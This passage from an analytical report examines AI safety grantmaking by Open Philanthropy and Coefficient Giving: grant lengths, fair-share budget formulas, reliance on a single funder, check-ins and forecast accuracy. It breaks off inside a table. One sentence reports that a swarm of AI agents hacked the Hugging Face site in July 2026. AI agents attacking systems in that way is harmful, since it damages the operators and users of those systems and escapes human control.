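Long terms also reduce the time that grantees spend raising money. At about 20 hours per investigation, three yearly grants would take roughly 60 hours, which isn't much for an organization with a budget of $1 million. The uncertainty is probably worse than the paperwork, since a group on one-year grants is never more than a year from possible closure. Grantees also wait for payment after approval, and in 2024 the median wait was 22 days for US nonprofits and 76 days for universities outside the United States.

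Longer grants can also save the funder staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on how much it can do. One long investigation may take less time than three short ones, although renewals are sometimes quicker, and investigators can skip the first stage when a renewal isn't much larger than the previous grant.

CSET's director, Murdick, said the center's funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Some of that freedom comes from loose restrictions, which a one-year grant could also have. But a group that has to prove itself every year will probably choose work that produces results within the year.

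### What speaks for a short term

The main argument for a short first grant is that the funder knows least about a group when it makes that grant. The default term of one or two years lets the funder see some results before it commits to more. A long first grant uses up money that the funder could have given to whichever new groups turned out best.

A one-year term is more useful when results appear soon. An investigator can tell within a year whether a new team has hired well and published anything. It may take much longer to judge whether a policy center has changed what a government does, and in that case the funder has to decide on renewal before there is much evidence.

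The field also changes quickly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy considered transformative AI within 20 years to be sooner than expected. By 2026 Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI work, thought it might come within the next few years. Coefficient Giving also warned applicants who looked at its older general support grants that its priorities change. A five-year plan written today could easily be out of date by its third year.

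Short timelines do not clearly favor short terms, however. If only a few years matter, spending part of each on a renewal uses up scarce time. Coefficient Giving argued in its 2026 update that organizations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. That argument supports early, generous payments and counts against holding money back just to wait for better evidence, but it doesn't establish how many years a grant should cover.

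A funder can combine the two approaches by promising a modest amount for a long period and adding to it when things go well, as Open Philanthropy did for CHAI and CSET. The group can count on keeping its core staff, and the funder keeps most of its discretion over growth, but the funder can't recover the core funding if the group does badly.

### What the option to stop is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much money flexibility can save. A group needs $1 million a year, and the funder can either promise three years now or decide each year whether to renew. There is a 30% chance that the funder will want to stop after the first year. Otherwise, it will want to fund all three.

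| | Cost if it wants to continue (70%) | Cost if it wants to stop (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year commitment | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly renewal, no exit grant | $3 million | $1 million | $2.4 million |
| Yearly renewal, one-year exit grant | $3 million | $2 million | $2.7 million |

Yearly renewal saves an expected $600,000 if the funder can stop without an exit grant. If the funder gives the group a year's exit grant so that it has time to adjust, the expected saving falls to $300,000. In general, the expected saving is the chance of stopping, times the annual cost, times the number of years of funding avoided after subtracting any covered by the exit grant.

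Even $300,000 is probably too high an estimate of the saving. The calculation counts money spent in the unwanted years as wasted, but a group can fall below the funder's bar and still do useful work. If its work were half as valuable as the best alternative, the saving would be $150,000. The funder would also have to pay for the extra investigations out of that saving. If insecure jobs made the group's work about a tenth less valuable over the three years, that alone would cancel most or all of the $300,000.

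Yearly renewal is more worthwhile when the funder is more likely to stop. With a full exit grant, it would save the funder $600,000 on an untested group with a 60% chance of disappointing it, but only $50,000 on an established group with a 5% chance. The larger saving could justify a good deal of insecurity. This is a good reason to start with short grants and lengthen them as a group proves itself, though the funder didn't quite do this with Redwood and FAR.AI.

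By the same arithmetic, a two-year first grant looks fairly cheap. It commits the funder to only one more year than a one-year grant with a possible renewal. If the funder would give a full year's exit grant to a group it didn't renew, the one-year grant saves no money.

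## Deciding what share of a grantee's budget to cover

The investigator also has to decide how much of a group's budget to cover during the grant. Open Philanthropy had no rule against paying more than half. It often did so, and sometimes paid as much as 95 percent. Some donors came to believe that it would never pay more than half. That belief seems to have come from a rule about a few global health charities and from Open Philanthropy's reluctance to be a group's only large donor.

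### Where the 50 percent figure came from

In November 2015, Good Ventures asked how much it should give to the few global health charities that GiveWell recommends most highly. Thousands of small donors also gave to these charities, and a very large gift might drive those donors away. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* compares three ways to deal with this risk.

Under the first, "funging", Good Ventures would wait until the small donors had made their December gifts and then fill the remaining gap. The charities would get all the money they could use well, but a small gift would only save Good Ventures money, and donors who noticed this would have good reason to give elsewhere. Under "matching", Good Ventures would add a dollar for every dollar that individuals gave. That would encourage them to give, but it would also let them decide how much Good Ventures spent and on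 which charities. Under "splitting", Good Ventures would decide on a fair share of the gap in advance and pay that share regardless of what anyone else did.

GiveWell chose splitting, with an exception for the most valuable gaps. Good Ventures would pay the greater of two amounts:

- 100 percent of the gaps that GiveWell thought somebody must fund
- 50 percent of all the gaps that looked clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and that suited individual donors

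The must-fund gaps came to $24.9 million. Half of the wider total was more, about $44.4 million, so GiveWell recommended that amount and left the rest for everyone else. If $60 million of the same total had been must-fund, Good Ventures would have paid $60 million, or about two thirds. Under this rule, Good Ventures would pay at least half unless it hit its overall budget for the year.

The rule lasted one season, and in 2016 Good Ventures began to set its gifts to these charities from an overall budget agreed with Open Philanthropy rather than by the size of the gaps. Splitting had never applied to Open Philanthropy's other grantees. Open Philanthropy considered case by case whether to leave room for other donors to those groups, and it generally filled the gaps it thought important. But in 2017 it aimed to cover about half the budget of one AI group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,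 which may have helped the belief to spread.

### What Karnofsky said in 2021

The clearest statement about other grantees is in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, an interview published in August 2021 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, said that 50 percent of a grantee's budget had only ever been a point at which the funder got nervous. Open Philanthropy was already above that level at many organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many AI safety groups.

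Karnofsky had seen people claim online that Open Philanthropy would never cover more than half of a grantee's budget, so each dollar from another donor would bring in a dollar from Open Philanthropy. This claim would naturally appeal to small donors, because a funder with such a cap can give only as much as everyone else combined, and a group held back by the cap would end up with $2 for every $1 it raised elsewhere. Karnofsky thought that gifts from others did have some multiplying effect, because they made Open Philanthropy more comfortable with a large grant, but that the effect was less than one-to-one.

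Open Philanthropy sometimes made what Karnofsky called fair-share calculations. Its staff estimated how much money could plausibly support a given organization, counting donors who give special weight to the long-run future. They then calculated Open Philanthropy's share of that money and covered the same share of the organization's need. This share was often closer to two thirds than half.

As a formula:

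**Funder's contribution = funding gap × (funder's eligible money ÷ all eligible money)**

Suppose a group has a funding gap of $3 million, and the funder holds $200 million of the $300 million that might support such a group. The funder's fair share is two thirds, so it pays $2 million and leaves $1 million for others. If new donors bring another $100 million into the field, the funder's share falls to one half, and it pays $1.5 million. The group then has to raise $500,000 more from others, which may be feasible if the new donors know about it. But if it can raise only $700,000 from others in either case, it ends up with $2.7 million at the higher share and $2.2 million at the lower one.

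A grant's share of the gap can be very different from its share of the budget. If the same group has a $5 million budget and other donors have already promised $2 million, a $2 million grant covers two thirds of the gap but 40 percent of the budget. A reader who confused the two would mistake the 2015 rule for a limit on how dependent a charity could become.

The hardest part of the formula is deciding what counts as eligible money. It could mean what donors own or what they plan to give this year, and it differs from group to group. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, while Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favors efforts to restrict AI. A university lab and a campaign for tighter laws would therefore have different likely donors. If nobody else would consider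 funding a group, the funder's fair share under the formula is 100 percent, so the funder pays the largest share where it has the fewest other donors to check its judgment.

### What one more dollar adds

A small donor who gives an AI group one more dollar might increase its total funding by anywhere from $0 to $2, depending on how the large donor reacts. The table covers a single year and assumes the group could still use more money.

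| Large donor's approach | Change in its own gift | Extra money for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Funging, with the whole remaining gap filled | $1 less | $0 |
| Two-thirds share, calculated after small donors give | 67 cents less | 33 cents |
| Splitting, with the amount fixed before small donors give | No change | $1 |
| Dollar-for-dollar matching | $1 more | $2 |
| Strict cap at half the budget, when the cap is what limits the gift | $1 more | $2 |

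A fair share fully protects the small donor's effect only if the large donor sets its grant before the small donor gives. That is harder with an AI group than it was with GiveWell's charities, which received most of their individual gifts in one month. An investigation can take several months, during which the group's other income may change. If the group reports a new gift of $300,000 halfway through, a funder that pays two thirds of the gap might cut its grant by $200,000.

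GiveWell discussed these options with Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University, and published notes as *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016). Ali had not come across splitting and knew of no research on quite this problem, but thought splitting was defensible because it gave small donors a clear target without requiring negotiations with each of them. Ali expected funging to take a couple of years to discourage donors, since people need time to learn that their gifts make no difference. Some donors might never stop giving, because people also give for the pleasure of contributing or to look generous.

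The notes also describe a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half of a gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then pay half of the remainder. With the $3 million gap, it would start with $1.5 million. If individuals then gave $700,000, it would add $400,000 and leave $400,000 unfilled, compared with $800,000 under plain splitting. Each extra dollar from an individual would add 50 cents to the grantee's total funding. This seems reasonable, though it is harder to explain to donors.

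### Objections to the even split

Some people thought half was far too low, given how rich Good Ventures was. Ben Hoffman's blog post *GiveWell*, part of a series about the charity evaluator, estimated that a $10 billion fortune would allow Good Ventures to give $500 million a year. All other donors had given about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015. Good Ventures' fair share would then be $500 million of the combined $540 million, or about 93 percent. Hoffman expected a more careful estimate to be lower, but still well over 80 percent.

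This comparison somewhat overstates Good Ventures' share, because it counts everything Good Ventures could give in a year but only what other donors gave through GiveWell. Even if those donors gave three times that amount to charity in total, or $120 million, Good Ventures' share would still be 81 percent, well above half.

Hoffman made the same argument in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had expected individual giving to grow, but more slowly if Good Ventures filled every gap, so it thought that what small donors might give in the long run was a better guide than what they gave now. A share based on current gifts would also reward donors for holding back, since Good Ventures would pay more whenever they gave less. Karnofsky thought 50 percent was within the range of a fair long-run share. Because it was obviously a round number, it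 was also easier to believe that Good Ventures wouldn't adjust it to suit its forecasts.

Karnofsky was right about the incentives, but the long-run estimate looks optimistic. By Hoffman's figures, other donors would need to give about $500 million a year before half was a fair share.

Hoffman also objected to splitting because it relied on distrust of other donors. Leaving good charities short of money makes sense if other donors will stop giving as soon as a rich one steps in, but nobody had shown that they would. Hoffman compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. A sensible way to play is to cooperate first and stop only if the other player does. Good Ventures could have filled the funding gaps, asked other donors about their plans, and changed its policy if they stopped giving.

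Karnofsky answered that full funding might be hard to reverse, and that Open Philanthropy had made the 2015 decision without much time to think. It also believed then that the last dollar Good Ventures would ever give away would do nearly as much good as a dollar for these charities. Holding some money back would therefore do little harm, whereas small donors driven away by full funding might move their money to something much worse. For an AI group, the answer depends on where its small donors would otherwise give, since driving them away does less harm if they would support another good AI group.

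Funging also raised a question of honesty. In a comment that Hoffman quotes, Karnofsky worried that it would make people who gave to GiveWell's charities supporters of Good Ventures' whole portfolio without knowing it. A dollar given for malaria nets would free a dollar of Good Ventures' money for a grant that the donor might strongly dislike. Splitting was meant to prevent this, but it works less well if the same gap remains a year later.

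If a large donor pays a fixed share of the remaining gap every year, it slowly funges other donors' gifts. Suppose its share is half, and a small donor gives $100 just after this year's payment. Next year the gap is $100 smaller than it would have been, so the large donor pays $50 less. It pays $25 less the year after, and $12.50 less the year after that. The charity then has only $12.50 more than it would have had without the gift. If the large donor's share were two thirds, less than $4 would remain.

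The effect is weaker if some needs lapse before anyone pays for them. The next table shows how much of a $100 gift eventually pays for something that would otherwise have gone unfunded, assuming new needs arrive at a steady rate.

| Unmet needs that lapse each year | Large donor pays half | Large donor pays two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $18 | $14 |
| 25 percent | $40 | $33 |
| 50 percent | $67 | $60 |

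Many of an AI group's needs probably lapse if they aren't met in time. If it can't afford an engineer this year, money that arrives next year won't recover the lost work. But if the group saves a small donor's gift, the investigator may see a larger bank balance at renewal and recommend a smaller grant. A small donor therefore probably adds most by paying for something the group will do soon. An early gift can also increase later grants if it helps a young group grow and the large donor then pays its share of a bigger gap. A funder could avoid the whole problem by calculating its share only on each year's new needs, but some old needs would then go unfilled.

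### The dangers of depending on one funder

Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours two reasons to be nervous about supplying nearly all of a group's money. The group loses some of its freedom, because it fears annoying a funder it can't replace. It is also less accountable than it should be, since it has to satisfy only a few people at one organization. Both problems can occur at once, as when a grantee follows every hint from a funder that has barely examined most of its work.

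The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared such a funder to a line manager who knows much less about the work than the people they manage. He had some experience of this, since Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

Karnofsky said staff treated any feedback to a grantee as high-stakes. They discussed whether to give it at all and how to phrase it so that the grantee would feel free to ignore it, and they sometimes decided to keep an opinion to themselves. Withholding an opinion keeps the grantee from treating a guess as an order, but it may also leave the grantee unaware of a doubt that matters at renewal. Karnofsky thought the best remedy was a good relationship between the grantee and the investigator, so that they could disagree openly.

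Open Philanthropy was much firmer about who controlled the money. When it backed a team inside a larger institution, it might insist on a "key person" provision, which let it stop paying and renegotiate if the leader left. It also refused to pay universities more than 10 percent for overhead. A university center can depend on one funder for nearly all its budget even when the grant is a tiny part of the university's, so the center's staff carry most of the risk.

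The same problem existed across the whole field. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy expected to hold more than half of all the money for improving the long-run future, which he described as unhealthy and personally stressful. It was difficult to have an ordinary conversation with people who might need a grant. In Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025, Berger similarly warned that a funder that wants to take charge of big problems may be tempted to think it has all the answers and to treat grantees almost as subcontractors.

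Open Philanthropy still had good reasons to pay a large share in some cases. A new group may have no fundraiser and no other donor who understands its work, and its director may do more good running the research than spending months raising the last $300,000. The 2015 rule, which covered must-fund gaps in full, was based on the same reasoning. But paying a large share makes it harder to stop funding a group later, and GiveWell already counted the possible cost of exit grants when considering grant size.

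### The committee that averaged its votes

By 2019 Open Philanthropy was worried about its oversight of several large grantees in effective altruism, including some that worked on the long-run future. A single program officer had been recommending the size of each grant. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes Open Philanthropy's attempt to improve this by forming a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers, who read material from the organizations and discussed how much more money each could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees and could save some of it for later. Each grant was the average of the members' figures.

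Averaging gives a lone enthusiast some influence. Suppose four of five members would give an unusual group nothing and the fifth would give it $2 million. A majority vote would give the group nothing, but the average is $400,000. Open Philanthropy wanted to preserve individual judgment because it was committed to hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will fail in the hope that a few will have a very large impact.

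The method has two weaknesses. Nobody on that committee thought $400,000 was the right amount, and it might be too little to run the project properly. The fifth member could also double the grant by voting for $4 million. The rule relies on members not exaggerating their votes, which may be realistic in a small group of people who trust one another.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it found it hard to understand the organizations well enough to oversee them properly, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated. If small donors give because they assume the large funder has checked everything, they diversify a group's income but add no scrutiny.

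The committee added more opinions to what was still one funder's decision. Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and passed its work to two teams, one for global catastrophic risks and one for global health and wellbeing.

### Dependence in 2026

In January 2026 FAR.AI, a technical safety group, announced more than $30 million in commitments made in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the principal supporters as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET, and the AI Safety Fund, which an AI industry body backs. It doesn't give the amount from each, but Coefficient Giving probably supplied most of the money, since Open Philanthropy's expansion grant of September 2025 was $28,675,000. If the total includes all of that grant and was no more than $35 million, Coefficient Giving's share was about 82 percent or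 more. The grant runs for three years and the others may be shorter, so Coefficient Giving's share of a single year's budget could be lower.

Some of the rest may also have come from Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy was a major funder of CSET from the start. FAR.AI said that having a range of funders made it more independent and better able to survive a change in the funding climate. That protection is limited because one funder gives so much more than the others. Still, FAR.AI has four other supporters that already know its work, so it is in a better position than the groups Karnofsky worried about, which had no other funders to turn to.

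A group can also depend on a funder's opinion more than on its money. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reported that Coefficient Giving and Longview had both evaluated and endorsed the nonprofit, which does research on preparing for transformative AI, and were recommending it to donors in their networks. *Forethought has room for more funding* mentions the same endorsements in answering why other funders had not filled its funding gap, and adds that Forethought might want to hire more people than it could afford. A group supported by ten donors on Coefficient Giving's advice might lose all of them if Coefficient Giving changed its mind, even though no single donor dominates its budget.

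New donors seem to be reducing Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding, from about 72 percent in 2025 to an expected 56 percent in 2026, according to estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If money given is a reasonable proxy for money available, the fair-share formula would cut Coefficient Giving's part of a $3 million gap from about $2.2 million to $1.7 million, and other donors would have to provide $1.3 million instead of $800,000.

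Some groups can't draw on all of the new money. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a group that campaigns against the company probably can't count on the foundation's money. Without that foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be about 65 percent, close to the two thirds that Karnofsky mentioned in 2021. Karnofsky thought then that the fair share might fall a lot, but for some groups it may hardly have fallen.

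The fall in the average is also weak evidence about the groups that Coefficient Giving likes best, since it is encouraging them to ask for more. Coefficient Giving reports that Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, with a three-year renewal worth more than twice what the funder gave it over the previous four years. When a funder increases its grants this quickly, a grantee can find several new donors and still depend on that funder as much as before.

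Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring in more donors, and some of them may be people who became rich at AI companies. Their gifts could make a group less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but they would create a conflict of interest for a group that tests those companies' models, especially if the donors still held shares.

Coefficient Giving is making larger grants partly so that organizations will be ready to use the money expected from new donors well. If those donors come, its share of their budgets can fall without anyone losing a grant, but if they don't, a group that has tripled its staff on one funder's money will need a much larger renewal just to keep those employees.

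## Checking progress and judging a renewal

When a group asks for more money, the investigator has to decide how much its results so far should count. Open Philanthropy originally expected to settle this with an in-depth, published review of every grant, but gave up that plan in March 2018, as its earliest grants were ending. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that tracking each grant closely had not told staff very much, because so many of the grants were risky. Many foundations require detailed reports to prove that a grantee spent the money exactly as agreed. Open Philanthropy had thought such reports might help it too, but found them of limited value.

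Staff would rely instead on light check-ins every six months or so, asking what was working, what had gone wrong and what the group planned to do next. Davis said the answers were central to decisions about whether to renew a grant and for how much.

### Updates, lessons and impact

Staff sort what they learn from a check-in under three headings:

- *Updates* are news that raises or lowers the good that staff expect from the grant, compared with what they expected when they made it. Meeting an objective usually counts as a positive update, because staff were rarely sure that it would happen.
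- *Lessons* are changes in an investigator's view of how to give well. Most grants produce none.
- *Impact* means that the grant has made the world better or worse. A new paper or hire is only an update. Impact requires a major milestone that staff are reasonably confident did some good.

Suppose an investigator recommends a grant that they think has a 50% chance of success, and it fails. That is bad news, but the investigator expected half of such grants to fail, so there is no lesson about how to choose them. If ten such grants failed in a row, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand times, the investigator should start to doubt their estimates. A single failure needn't count against the grantee either. Davis noted that groups doing advocacy or science often do roughly what they promised and still don't get the result they wanted.

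One of Davis's examples, from outside AI, is Fed Up, a campaign aimed at the US Federal Reserve that Open Philanthropy supported in 2014 and 2015. Over the next year the campaign found partners in all 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, met 10 of the 12 regional presidents and attracted a lot of press coverage. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for 2016 and again for 2017. None of these results shows that the campaign changed the central bank's policy, so by Davis's definitions they were only updates, but they were enough for a renewal.

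Open Philanthropy did not renew its grant to Protect the People, which helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The program placed 58 farmers in 2016, short of its goal of 150. Staff also found that American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than staff had expected, and that the visa process was too bureaucratic for the program to grow easily. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms obtained 59 visas for Haitian farmers. A later review might have been more favorable, but a funder usually has to decide before all the results are in.

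Davis described such clear cases as exceptions. Most grants for policy work or field building had not clearly succeeded or failed by the time they ended, and much of Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking funds these kinds of work.

### The renewal investigation

The 2018 policy also shortened the renewal process. Investigators could skip the first approval stage, "strong interest", and go back to the original case for the grant. They tried to answer the questions left open there and scored their earlier predictions. Then they asked whether more work on the project was worthwhile and whether the strategy needed to change.

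Coefficient Giving now describes a narrower shortcut, which applies only to renewals that aren't much larger than the previous grant. A group that wants to triple its budget should therefore expect to repeat the early discussion. This seems right, because good work by ten people is weaker evidence of how well thirty would do.

When considering a renewal, the investigator gives more weight to the group's progress than in the first investigation, but also examines the case for another round of funding, since a group may have finished an excellent study of chip exports and have nothing equally useful to do next. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports, so the investigator relies mainly on check-ins and whatever the group has published. Some grants, especially small ones, don't have check-ins.

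When the AI teams consider a renewal, they are now often deciding whether to help the grantee grow. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff put special effort into scaling up the grantees that have performed best. An investigator therefore has to judge how good a group is compared with others, which is harder than judging whether it did roughly what it promised.

### How well investigators predict

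The predictions should make that judgment less vague. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the first numerical forecasts to early 2016. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that investigators can attach predictions, each with a probability and a date, to the case for a grant. One investigator gave a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts within three months, and another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

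By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions across all causes and scored 743 of them as true or false. Events mostly happened about as often as staff had predicted. The main exception was events that staff had thought more than 90% likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these.

Prieto also measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

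**Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only somewhat better. Its staff knew roughly how uncertain they were but weren't very good at telling which events would happen. According to Prieto, a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, suggested that one reason may be that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, without gathering much information.

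One missed prediction, which may have been a quick guess, therefore shouldn't count much against a grantee. Missing four out of five predictions about things the grantee largely controls, such as hiring, is much stronger evidence of a problem.

Another weakness of the scores, which Prieto acknowledged, is that the investigator who makes a prediction usually also scores it. Unclear cases may therefore get a generous reading. One sample prediction gave an 80% chance that "we will want to renew" the grant, and the investigator who wrote it would have had considerable influence over whether it came true. Many predictions also stay unscored until a renewal, so if investigators are less careful about scoring grants they don't renew, the record will overrepresent grants that went well.

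### When a renewal has to begin

The investigator often has to start judging a grant long before it ends. The table uses the upper end of Coefficient Giving's usual times for investigation and approval, and the 2024 median times from formal approval to payment.

| | Typical grant to a US nonprofit | Complex grant to a foreign university |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 3 months | 6 months |
| Conditional approval | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
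| Payment | 22 days | 76 days |
| Total | About 4 months | About 9 months |
| Latest start, one-year grant | During month 8 | End of month 3 |
| Six-monthly check-ins by then | 1 | 0 |
| Latest start, two-year grant | During month 20 | End of month 15 |
| Six-monthly check-ins by then | 3 | 2 |

A US nonprofit with a one-year grant has had the money for less than eight months when the renewal investigation has to begin. If it spent the first three months hiring, the investigator can see less than five months of work by the full team. More results will arrive during the investigation, but a research group may not have published anything by the end of it. The foreign university's renewal investigation would have to start before its first check-in, when there is almost nothing to judge. This is another reason to give universities longer terms.

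If the investigation starts after the latest date in the table, the group has to cover the delay from its reserves. A group that spends $1 million a year needs about $83,000 for each month of delay. If the investigation starts on the day the grant ends, the US nonprofit with that budget needs about $350,000 in reserves, and a university center needs about $750,000.

Such a late start may once have been normal. In an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's guide to its process, the renewal investigation began when a grant reached its close date, but in the current version it begins as that date approaches. A group with a two-year grant would do well to raise renewal at its 18-month check-in, and one with a one-year grant at its only check-in before the deadline.

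Many renewals will go faster than the times in the table. According to the earlier guide, an investigation could take a week or less when staff already knew an organization well, and Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations since. Past grantees can also go straight to their last investigator, so they tend to avoid the queue for newcomers. Under the AI governance call, Coefficient Giving aimed to answer a short first application within three weeks and a full proposal within three more, all before an investigation began. But the payment times are medians, so half of all grantees wait longer, and a group can't count on being paid quickly.

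### Papers, policy and people

Papers are the easiest output to count. In its AI governance call, Open Philanthropy gave examples of research it valued, including a study of trends in the computing power used to train AI and a paper on testing models for extreme risks. It also suggested asking whether any plausible result of a proposed study would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. At renewal, an investigator can ask whether anyone has acted on the result.

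A grant's real effects may take years to appear, so the investigator may also ask experts what they think of the work. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016 with papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But if the funder picks experts who share its assumptions, they may miss the same problems it does.

The funder also has to avoid rewarding only the findings it expects. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes two studies by groups Open Philanthropy had supported. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The studies looked at somewhat different conditions, so both may have been right. Berger and Oehlsen present this disagreement as a strength of their grantmaking,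 and it is, provided that groups with reassuring results have the same chance of renewal as those with alarming ones.

Policy influence is much harder to judge. If a law passes after a think tank recommends it, dozens of other groups may have recommended it too. Even when the influence is clear, the law may not have helped. In 2020 Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grantmaking, publicly wondered whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favoring countries with lower safety standards. An investigator at that time could have taken a new law as evidence that a grantee was effective without knowing whether the law's impact was good or bad.

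Even evaluators who specialize in measurement have trouble with this kind of work. When GiveWell (2026) reviewed its grants for technical assistance, meant to influence government systems over several years, it found them even harder to evaluate than it had expected, because data sources disagreed and shocks such as COVID-19 forced some projects to change. It plans to speak to more people in the countries concerned and look for ways to check grantees' data independently. An AI investigator could fairly easily speak to more people too, by calling the officials whom a think tank claims to have influenced.

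A more expensive approach is to pay for a separate study. Good Ventures' *Center for Global Development — Impact Evaluation Case Studies* records a $100,000 grant in 2019 for a development think tank to evaluate its own past influence. The think tank planned to study both its successes and policy ideas that had not yet produced results, which makes the study more useful than a list of successes, though it was still judging itself. A study at that price makes no sense for a $200,000 grant, but it would add only about 0.15 percent to the cost of the latest grants to Redwood or Epoch AI.

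For training programs, the usual measure is how many participants go on to work in the field. Alexander Berger reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that over 80 percent of scholars from MATS, which runs research fellowships of 10 to 12 weeks, had gone on to work in AI safety and security. Open Philanthropy had supported the program that became MATS since 2019. But people who apply for such a fellowship probably already want to work on AI safety. If 60 percent of the scholars would have done so anyway, the program changed the careers of about 20 in every 100, and if 75 percent would have, about 5. The program might also have made all of them better at the work, which the percentage doesn't measure.

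### Evaluations of past grants

After giving up full reviews of single grants, Open Philanthropy tried to evaluate whole areas of its work. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported that the criminal justice and farm animal teams had written internal reviews of their grants, but he didn't mention one for AI. Open Philanthropy then began to build an impact evaluation team to check such reviews with some independence. Morgan Davis, who had written the post on check-ins, led the team.

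Progress was slow. In the next annual review, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported one major case study and several smaller ones in progress. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the case studies, partly because many drew on frank conversations with grantees. It had no reliable, repeatable process. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, he announced that Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" the work after staff changes and a shift toward finding new causes.

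The most detailed public evidence on AI-related grants comes from the capacity building team. In late 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of whom were involved or interested in work to improve the long-run future, which includes AI safety. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* says that staff and their advisers mainly invited people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good. The survey asked what had helped them most, and staff used the answers to divide the credit among 34 organizations, groups and pieces of writing.

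In the survey, organizations received 60–70 percent of the credit, books and other writing 20–30 percent, and local groups and discussion platforms 10–20 percent. The most consistently influential organizations included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, all of which Open Philanthropy funded. Before the survey, the team had thought a few efforts might be more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The actual differences were large but much smaller than that, which is some reason to keep renewing grants to a fairly wide range of groups.

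The survey has serious limits, which Rose acknowledged. It mostly reached people for whom things had gone well, so it provided little evidence about people these groups had put off. The funder and its advisers also chose whom to count as promising, and they may have favored people who think as they do. Most of the effects seemed to date from 2015 to 2018, two to five years before the survey, so a similar survey today would probably miss much of what a training program had done in its latest grant period.

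Research, including unpublished analysis, suggested that past grants had mostly been bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. In 2022, Claire Zabel, who led the team, therefore expected most similar grants to clear the bar and cut the time spent evaluating them. Zabel thought the team usually learns much less from its fifth evaluation of a grantee than from its first. The team used that time to create new programs, and its annual commitments rose from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021.

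The technical safety and governance teams don't seem to have published anything comparable. Other funders and teams have an easier job because they can count their results. For instance, Open Philanthropy's program on effective giving reported that its grantees had raised about $430 million for charity in 2023 and 2024. It valued the part that wouldn't have been raised anyway at about $160 million.

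GiveWell reviews some past grants two to three years after making them and publishes what it finds. It discovered an error 12 days after publishing *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* and corrected its impact estimates. AI grantmaking teams can't estimate lives saved in the same way, but they could publish the original predictions for some older grants and say which came true.

### Whether light check-ins protect weak grantees

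A skeptic might say that this system makes it too easy for a weak group to keep its funding. The group describes its own progress in a short call with an investigator who once argued for the grant and may have become friendly with the group's director. If the group has achieved nothing visible, everyone involved can say that success was always unlikely.

Open Philanthropy replies that hits-based giving should produce many failures, so a funder that cut off every group without a success would also cut off some of the best. Berger argued in the essay that discussed MATS that a very large possible benefit can outweigh a funder's limited ability to learn and adjust along the way. Redwood is an example of a success that came late. Smith reports that OpenAI brought it in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, about five years after Open Philanthropy's first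 grants to Redwood. An investigator considering an early renewal could not have counted on that. Still, one success picked out afterwards doesn't show how many less successful groups deserved their renewals.

An example with invented numbers shows which parts of the reply are right. Suppose an investigator thinks a group is equally likely to be strong or weak. In each grant period, strong groups have a 20% chance of a breakthrough and weak groups have a 5% chance. Strong groups miss their basic milestones, such as hiring a team and finishing a first study, 20% of the time, compared with 60% for weak groups.

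| What the investigator sees | If the group is strong | If it is weak | Chance that it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough in one period | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| No breakthrough in three periods | 51% | 86% | 37% |
| Missed milestones in one period | 20% | 60% | 25% |

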